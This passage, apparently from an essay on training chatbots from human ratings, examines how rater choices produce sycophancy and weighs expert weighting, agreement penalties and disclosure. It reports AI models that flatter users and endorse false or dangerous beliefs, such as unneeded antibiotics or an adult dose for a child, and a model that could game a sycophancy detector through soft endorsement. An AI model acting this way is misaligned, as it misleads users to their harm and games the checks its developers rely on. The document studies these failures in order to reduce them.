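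$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives the chatbot's answers, less the usual penalty for drift. At each step, training improves the score of the group that is currently worst off.

The researchers tested this on raters simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with conflicting preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first was ten times larger, which is worse than guessing. In one comparison, a chatbot trained on the 10:1 mixture beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min version won 58% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

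This method is attractive if the groups differ about length or tone, but if one group is deferential, it protects that group's taste for agreement. Suppose 95% of raters score corrections 1 and endorsements 0, and the other 5% do the reverse. Ignoring the penalty for drift, the max-min solution is to endorse the tablets in half of all replies. The result would be the same if the smaller group were only 1% of raters, because group size doesn't enter the formula.

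The result also depends on comparing scores across groups, but preference comparisons provide no basis for this. A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores within a group, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores would leave the predictions unchanged but make the other group always count as the worst off. A developer has to choose a common zero and scale, and that choice can determine which group is protected.

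Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, handle disagreement among raters in robot control by training four scoring components and blending them differently for each movement. Their method had the best average results in all three sets of tasks. The blend depends only on the movement, so the method needs no information about who judged it. A chatbot version might therefore learn that people apply several standards to medical advice, but it couldn't identify which of those standards nurses used.

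### Choosing whom to ask

Weights adjust judgements that the developer has already paid for. It may be cheaper to send each comparison to a rater with the relevant expertise. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models expertise as varying with the question as well as the rater, so a rater's choices become more reliable as a comparison gets closer to her speciality.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested routing by expertise with four simulated teachers on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Sending each comparison to the teacher who knew most about it, rather than to a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. The pole results varied widely between the five runs. The experiment gives an upper limit on what routing can do, since the program was given each teacher's exact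 level of expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that nobody can observe expertise directly in people, and suggest estimating it from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. That would have the same flaw as a consistency filter, because a consistent mistake would look like expertise.

Some comparisons fall outside every teacher's speciality. If the woman with the flu also asks whether her employer can make her come to work, one reply might be right about the antibiotics but wrong about the law. A nurse and a lawyer might then have good reasons to prefer different replies. The researchers tried asking teachers to compare similar behaviours, so that both fell within one speciality. This slightly improved results on the walking task but worsened them on the pole task, possibly because the program chose pairs too similar to learn much from. A chatbot developer could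 instead ask the nurse and the lawyer separate questions.

Routing also removes a safeguard. If only the nurse sees the flu pair, nobody else's vote will reveal that she was tired or clicked the wrong button.

### Correcting the reward instead of the pool

A developer can also adjust the scores without changing the raters. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest adjustment that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. When a message expresses a false belief, they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with the belief.

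Since training weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by a further $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. As before, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement stops rising when the two averages are equal:

$$m_1\, e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training reduces agreement without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change how corrections rank against each other, so the model keeps what raters taught it about explaining them clearly and kindly.

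In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored half a point higher, $\beta$ was 2, and training raised agreement from 40% to 64%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which brings agreement back to 40%. At that rate, many people would still take leftover antibiotics. Reducing agreement to 10% would require a penalty of about 1.4.

Calculating a separate penalty for each message would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all messages with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on some messages if it falls on others. Both versions are untested, but the researchers cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

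The penalty requires a detector for both whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. If the detector measured only agreement, a penalty of 1.4 would also apply when the user is right, and a model that would have agreed with correct users 90% of the time would do so only 35% of the time. Fein and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to subtract agreement from reward models.

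If false beliefs are uncommon, many of even an accurate detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose a tenth of messages contain a false belief, and a detector classifies both true and false beliefs correctly 92% of the time. It would flag 16.4% of messages, and 44% of those flags would be wrong. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* matched human labels about 92% of the time, though on a different judgement and a different mix of examples.

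Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against the detector may exploit its systematic errors, since soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. For example, a model penalized for calling the antibiotics a good plan might learn to explain how to space out the tablets instead.

The penalty still requires expertise, because someone has to train the detector to recognize that antibiotics don't cure flu, but it changes the experts' task. A nurse could label claims as true or false without having to decide how warm the reply should be, and one label would apply to every pair of answers to anyone who holds the same belief.

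*From Preference Data to Personalization* proposes a gentler use of the same information. Developers would check whether the user's claim in each comparison was valid, then reweight the comparisons so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user should be corrected. Reweighting can reduce the influence of bad comparisons, but if nearly all the raters chose the response that endorsed the user's claim, there are few good comparisons to replace them.

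Which method is worth trying depends on why the raters chose as they did:

| Method | Ignorance | Inattention | Deference | Differing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weights from known answers | Helps on the subjects tested | Helps | Helps if the test includes users who are wrong | Unsuitable, as there is no answer key |
| Dawid–Skene reliability | Helps if most raters are right; otherwise penalises experts | Helps | Helps only if deferential raters are a minority | Treats the minority as unreliable |
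| Post-stratification | Little effect | Little effect | Matches the population's level at best | Helps, at a cost in precision |
| Consistency filter | Removes guesses, keeps firm misconceptions | Helps | Little effect, or strengthens it | Removes people who are torn |
| Jury learning | Helps if experts get seats | Little effect | Depends on who gets seats | Helps, once someone has set the jury |
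| Protecting the worst-off group | Can protect a misconception | Little effect | Can protect it | Helps if scores are comparable across groups |
| Sending comparisons to specialists | Helps if the developer can identify expertise | Little effect | Untested | Unsuitable |
| Agreement penalty | Helps if the detector knows the facts | Little effect | Helps, with the same condition | Unsuitable where no fact is in dispute |

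## Whether experts' judgements may count for more

Under the rule that weights raters by accuracy, a nurse who is right 90% of the time outweighs five lay raters who disagree with her. That rule is enough if a developer only wants to know what antibiotics do. But her ratings also affect how a chatbot speaks to people who did not choose her as a rater, and some of them would prefer a different kind of answer. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people who know more should have more say over others.

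### From knowing more to counting for more

The argument for giving experts' judgements more weight is that some answers are better than others and some people are better at telling which. The first premise is plainly true of the flu message. The second has less evidence than one might expect, since few studies have tested which answers experts choose. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a further principle that connects knowledge with influence.

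John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that everybody should have a vote, but some people should have several. He reasoned that when two people with a shared interest disagree, one of them has to give way, and it is worse if the wiser one does. One of his scales, quoted by the economics website Econlib, gives an unskilled labourer one vote, a skilled labourer two, a foreman three, and a farmer or manufacturer three or four.

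Mill attached three conditions to giving educated people extra votes, and a developer could borrow them. Anyone, however poor, should be able to earn the extra votes by passing an examination. The educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else combined. Under that limit, if nurses made up a tenth of a rater pool, each could count for at most nine lay raters. Finally, the principle covers only joint concerns, so in a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow his own opinion, even if somebody else is much wiser.

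The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), would go further and take the vote away from people who lack basic political knowledge. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence. The defendant has a grievance even if the verdict is correct, and even if the same jurors decided every other case with care. Brennan concludes that competent people must make each such decision competently. By that standard, raters' high average accuracy wouldn't excuse the comparisons they clicked through without reading.

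The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics but denies that this entitles them to rule. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, whether Catholics may govern everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism is true. Estlund thinks expertise justifies power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that they could accept any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't.

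Brennan replies that he only needs to show that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be. He accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that a voting test seems to violate it, because reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. But he considers universal suffrage the greater injustice. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues instead that the requirement doesn't rule out giving some people extra votes. For raters, Brennan's reply supports dropping people who fail a basic test, but gives much less support to tripling the weight of those who do best.

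Estlund's other objection is that a group selected for education may share some trait that distorts its judgement. Researchers can control for race, class, gender and religion only because they have learned to look for them. Ingham and Wiens generalise this objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting people for the competence they display can itself produce a biased group. Suppose every member of an expert panel follows the same guideline, which is wrong on 15% of questions. Each expert is right 85% of the time, and so is the panel's majority. The majority of a group of 101 lay people who are each right 60% of the time and err independently would be right 98% of the time. Real lay raters seldom err so independently, but a developer can't assume that a panel of individually better judges will reach better verdicts.

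### Whether a developer rules anyone

These arguments concern laws, which the police enforce. Brennan limits his principle to high-stakes decisions imposed by force, and a chatbot that corrects a user does not force anything on her. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether a company could still coerce people through the values it builds into a model. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces the user no more than a vegan supermarket does if he can easily go to another assistant or to the butcher, but it may be coercive if everybody has to shop through that one assistant.

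Correcting someone restricts her even less than refusing her request does. The woman with the flu can read that antibiotics won't help and take them anyway, even if only one chatbot exists. So Estlund's question loses much of its force here, because a nurse whose ratings lead a chatbot to correct people doesn't become anyone's boss.

Influence can need a justification even when nobody is coerced. About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, and a pool that small can shape what a very large number of people read. This makes ignorance among raters more harmful, which favours experts, but it also makes any bias the experts share more harmful. The data that train everybody's chatbot are a joint concern by Mill's test, although the reply to one user may be a private matter.

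The freedom to leave also protects users only if the alternatives differ. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against monopolies and against systems that all have the same values. Meta's researchers found that 21 models expressed a narrow range of values in their English replies, so someone who dislikes one chatbot's manner may find much the same elsewhere. If competing developers hire the same specialists and give them similar guidelines, giving experts' judgements more weight could narrow the choice further.

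### A dose, a moral question and a plea for comfort

The case for giving experts' judgements more weight is close to its strongest on questions like medication dosage, which Coyne uses as his example of a question on which raters should give evidence about a fact. For example, a father might write that his six-year-old is tall for her age, so he will give her an adult dose of paracetamol. One reply agrees, and the other tells him not to and explains how to find the right dose. Brennan describes a physician who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out in alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the right one, the physician has done wrong by exposing the patient to a needless risk. This objection doesn't depend on anyone being forced, so it also applies to a company that lets raters guess about children's doses.

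Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends a modest form of rule by experts, in which institutions decide questions within their own non-political fields. She points out that governments increasingly hand urgent problems to such institutions. The usual objection, that expert rule excludes everyone else from decisions that concern them, does not apply when a pharmacist judges the dose, because the father loses no say he could reasonably want.

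A developer who wants to rely on pharmacists' judgements must first identify the pharmacists. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts' authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if obeying the experts doesn't recreate much the same problem. A developer who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one may be no better at telling a pharmacist from an impostor. This is a practical risk, as with the survey platform whose respondents seem to have invented postgraduate degrees. The developer can avoid most of this risk with pharmacists by checking the register of those whom a competent body has examined and licensed, but no comparable body certifies people who give advice about quarrels.

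A developer could also set its own test, but tests miss some kinds of competence. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her well-informed sister advises. She would fail an exam but might still vote well. Similarly, a lay rater who always checks the package leaflet would fail a pharmacology quiz but get the father's dose right. Testing people on comparisons like the ones they will judge, with the sources they will have, would let her qualify. It would also satisfy Mill's condition that anyone may try to qualify.

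Suppose a woman writes that assisted dying is always wrong, and wants the chatbot to confirm that her terminally ill brother would be wrong to choose it. One reply agrees with her, and the other explains why thoughtful people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people differ over which reasons matter, how much each weighs, and whether there is a single right answer at all. So nobody can justify a verdict by pointing to a known truth. Condorcet's argument for majorities doesn't help either, since it assumes there is a correct answer for the majority to find.

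Whether moral experts exist is itself disputed. Steingrüber and Baum cite a proposal by Riesen and Boespflug to anchor AI in moral expertise, and they describe a rule that experts could use when they are unsure which moral view is right. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness". Suppose a developer gives 70% credence to views on which agreeing with the woman is slightly better than not agreeing (+1) and 30% to views on which it is much worse (−5). The expected value is

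$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8$$

so the chatbot shouldn't simply agree. But someone had to choose the percentages and decide that a point means the same on every moral view. The max-min method has the same difficulty when it compares scores across groups of raters.

Specialists can contribute to the moral question without deciding it. Steingrüber and Baum divide moral judgement into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them into a verdict. Specialists can help with the first step by adding reasons that other people missed. A palliative doctor may know that the brother's pain is treatable, and an ethicist may notice that the woman's argument would also forbid switching off a ventilator. But their training doesn't clearly make them better at weighing reasons, the step on which reasonable people disagree most.

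People who have nursed a dying relative know things that professionals may not. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know, to argue that often only those in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. This calls for variety among raters more than proportional representation. If one person in 1,000 has some relevant experience, a random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including nobody who has it, so a developer who wants that knowledge has to recruit people for it. But first-hand experience doesn't settle moral questions, since two people who nursed the same parent can reach opposite views.

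Letting the public decide has problems of its own. Steingrüber and Baum note that any vote needs rules, which some people may reasonably reject. They also worry that a very diverse public may agree on too little to guide a model. For example, nearly everyone might accept "be kind to the woman", but that principle doesn't determine whether a model should agree with her.

In the last case, a man has put his savings into his brother's failing restaurant and asks the chatbot to tell him he did the right thing. An accountant can judge whether it was a bad investment and whether he can still get out. If the contract lets him withdraw until Friday, a reply that only comforts him could cost him his savings. If the money is gone, the accountant has less to add. She has no special standing to judge whether helping a brother was worth the loss, and Mill would leave that to the man himself.

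Comforting him isn't sycophantic in itself under Li and colleagues' definition. The chatbot can tell him that he was generous, but telling him that the restaurant was a safe investment would be sycophantic, however much he would like to hear it.

### Whether a wish for agreement should count

If people like being agreed with, a developer has to decide whether to treat this as a preference to satisfy, like a taste for short answers, or as a distortion to remove. Choosing better-informed raters can't solve that problem.

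The preference seems real. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 398 people to four versions of the same model. They told one version to put accuracy above agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unchanged. About half the participants discussed policy questions with the model, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. The table compares three of the versions and gives their accuracy in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

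| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than all the others |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | More trustworthy than the accurate version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

The low ratings may reflect the accurate model's manner rather than a rejection of the truth. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the instructions that made the model accurate also told it to point out problems in people's reasoning. The more flattering version wasn't rated higher than the ordinary one, although each study had about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a modest difference. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than for anything else.

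The argument for counting a preference for agreement is that adults may decide for themselves what they want to read. A company that overrides them has to claim that it knows their interests better than they do, and people have good reason to distrust such claims. It also can't easily say which other preferences it would leave alone, since the same reasoning would presumably let it discount a wish for jokes.

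Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that respect for people's preferences can itself be a reason to ignore some of them. He offers several grounds, most of which apply to sycophancy. Choices can misrepresent what people want. A father who likes a reply approving an adult dose for his child wants the child to be healthy, and likes the reply only because he believes it. People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker's repeated attempts to quit are better evidence of what she wants than her smoking is, and someone who asks for truthfulness and then enjoys flattery may be in the same position.

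Another of Goodin's grounds is that people can agree to give up a benefit if everyone else does too. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. We might each enjoy being told we were right in a quarrel, but we would also have to live with partners and colleagues whose chatbots had told them the same. A person could therefore sensibly agree to give up being flattered if chatbots stopped flattering everyone else too.

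Goodin also argues that satisfying some preferences would destroy something they depend on. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a country gains nothing when its own colony grants it diplomatic recognition, because the colony had no choice. Similarly, the man with the restaurant wants someone who could have said otherwise to tell him he did the right thing, and a model that reassures everybody can't give him that. I find this the best of Goodin's arguments here, but it has a gap, since people may enjoy reassurance without asking whether it was freely given.

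The charge of paternalism remains. Goodin's own defence of overriding people's choices relies on public officials who have no personal stake and must answer to voters. A chatbot company has a stake in counting users' wish for agreement, because it earns more when they come back, and voters cannot remove it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different difficulty. If people construct their preferences at the moment of choosing, as behavioural economists have found, there may be no stable "purified" preference behind a user's click for a developer to uncover.

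Defenders of intervention reply that influence is unavoidable. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* (Kniess, 2021) sets out their premise that the design of our surroundings always makes some choices easier than others. Training on raw clicks is also a design decision that favours some answers over others, so counting every vote equally isn't neutral. But a developer still has to justify which answers its design favours. A better reply is that a correction leaves the father who reads it with every option he had before and more knowledge about one of them.

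*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) avoids part of the dispute by arguing that raters mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, as one might judge a reference letter, rather than report what they personally want. Their choices are then data about that standard. Training would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. Such an assistant respects people's values, leaves hard choices to them and helps them choose with better information. It would treat a user's wish for agreement as information about the user, but that wish wouldn't determine what it should write.

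On this view, the wording of the question put to raters matters a great deal. Goodin describes Thai villagers who said beforehand how they would vote on public works and then voted differently, because community concerns had gained importance during the discussion. Raters might shift similarly if a developer asked which reply the chatbot should send to anyone who writes a given message, instead of which reply they like. Nobody has tested whether that would reduce sycophancy, but it would let raters discount their own taste for flattery, which is easier to defend than having a company discount it for them.

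A user's wishes about how the chatbot responds can count in full. If the man with the restaurant writes that he wants sympathy and no advice, the chatbot can respect that unless he would miss the chance to withdraw by Friday without advice. But his wish doesn't make a false statement about the contract true, so it shouldn't affect how raters score that statement.

### Different raters for different questions

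Coyne's proposal to split rating into separate dimensions follows this line fairly closely. Experts would have extra weight only on the questions they know about. Applied to the three messages, it might look like this:

| Message | Question | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| The child's dose | Is the dose safe? | Pharmacists |
| | How blunt should the warning be? | The developer, after hearing from parents |
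| Assisted dying | Are the medical and legal facts right? | Doctors and lawyers |
| | Does the reply miss a serious consideration? | Ethicists, patients and carers |
| | Should the chatbot take a side? | A representative panel |
| The restaurant | Can he still withdraw, and does the reply make that clear? | Accountants or lawyers |
| | Is the reply kind? | People who have been through something similar |

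This arrangement weakens Estlund's objection, because the pharmacist gives evidence about doses and gets no extra say over tone. Coyne also cites experiments in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. Rating aspects separately requires more recruiting and computation, and Coyne accepts that at some point adding more aspects will stop being worth it.

Some questions are hard to split into aspects that raters can judge separately. A reply to the man with the restaurant could contain only true sentences and still mislead him by mentioning Friday's deadline in the last line, after four paragraphs of sympathy. It is hard to say whether that is a fault of accuracy or of tone, and raters who judge one aspect each might all pass it. Raters may also let one aspect affect their judgement of another, as the crowdworkers did when they found fewer errors in confident answers.

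The hardest part is recombining the scores. Suppose pharmacists give the correction 3 points for accuracy and the endorsement 0, while other raters give the correction 1 point for warmth and the endorsement 3. If the total is accuracy plus $w$ times warmth, the correction wins 4 to 3 at $w = 1$, but the endorsement wins 6 to 5 at $w = 2$. Whoever sets $w$ therefore decides whether the chatbot approves the adult dose, even though the pharmacists' ratings are the same in both cases.

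Coyne answers that every method weighs values against each other, even when a single overall rating hides this, and that developers can also ask whether they, experts or the public should decide the weighting. That is fair, but it leaves open who should decide. For dangerous errors, a developer can avoid using $w$ by rejecting any reply that fails the pharmacists' check and ranking the rest by warmth. Steingrüber and Baum mention a similar arrangement, in which experts may veto particular reasons the public gives. A veto works for the child's dose but would work badly for the assisted-dying message, where the experts would be vetoing other people's values.

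### Who answers for the result

A company that sets $w$ at 2 could still advertise that pharmacists trained its model, and so appear less responsible for the harm that follows. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Expert weighting makes this more tempting because a profession's name reassures people. The claim can be true even when the experts have little influence. If doctors supply 500 of 10,000 health comparisons and each of theirs counts double, they have 9.5% of the total weight.

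A developer can consult experts and remain just as accountable. A hospital that follows a consultant's advice is still accountable to its patients for choosing the consultant and acting on the advice.

Outsiders could check such claims if companies published more about how they collect and use ratings. Coyne groups the decisions into selecting raters, instructing them, validating their work and combining their judgements, and observes that technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all. His groups make a workable list for disclosure:

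| Decision | What a company could publish | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Qualifications, who verified them, and each group's share of comparisons by subject | Whether "doctors rated our health answers" describes most of the data |
| Instructions | The full guidelines, including how to rank accuracy against warmth | Whether raters judged for themselves or applied company policy |
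| Validation | The tests raters took, and how many people the company removed and why | Whether it dropped people for being wrong or for disagreeing with staff |
| Combination | The weights of raters and dimensions, and how often staff overruled a verdict | Who decided when accuracy and warmth conflicted |

For sycophancy, the most useful addition would be a sample of comparisons in which the user is wrong, matched with others in which the user is right. It would show how each group of raters voted and which answer the reward model scored higher. If the pharmacists chose the correction but the reward model scored the endorsement higher, the company couldn't blame the pharmacists. An independent auditor should draw the sample, since the company could leave out embarrassing pairs. The auditor could also read users' messages in confidence and publish only the totals.
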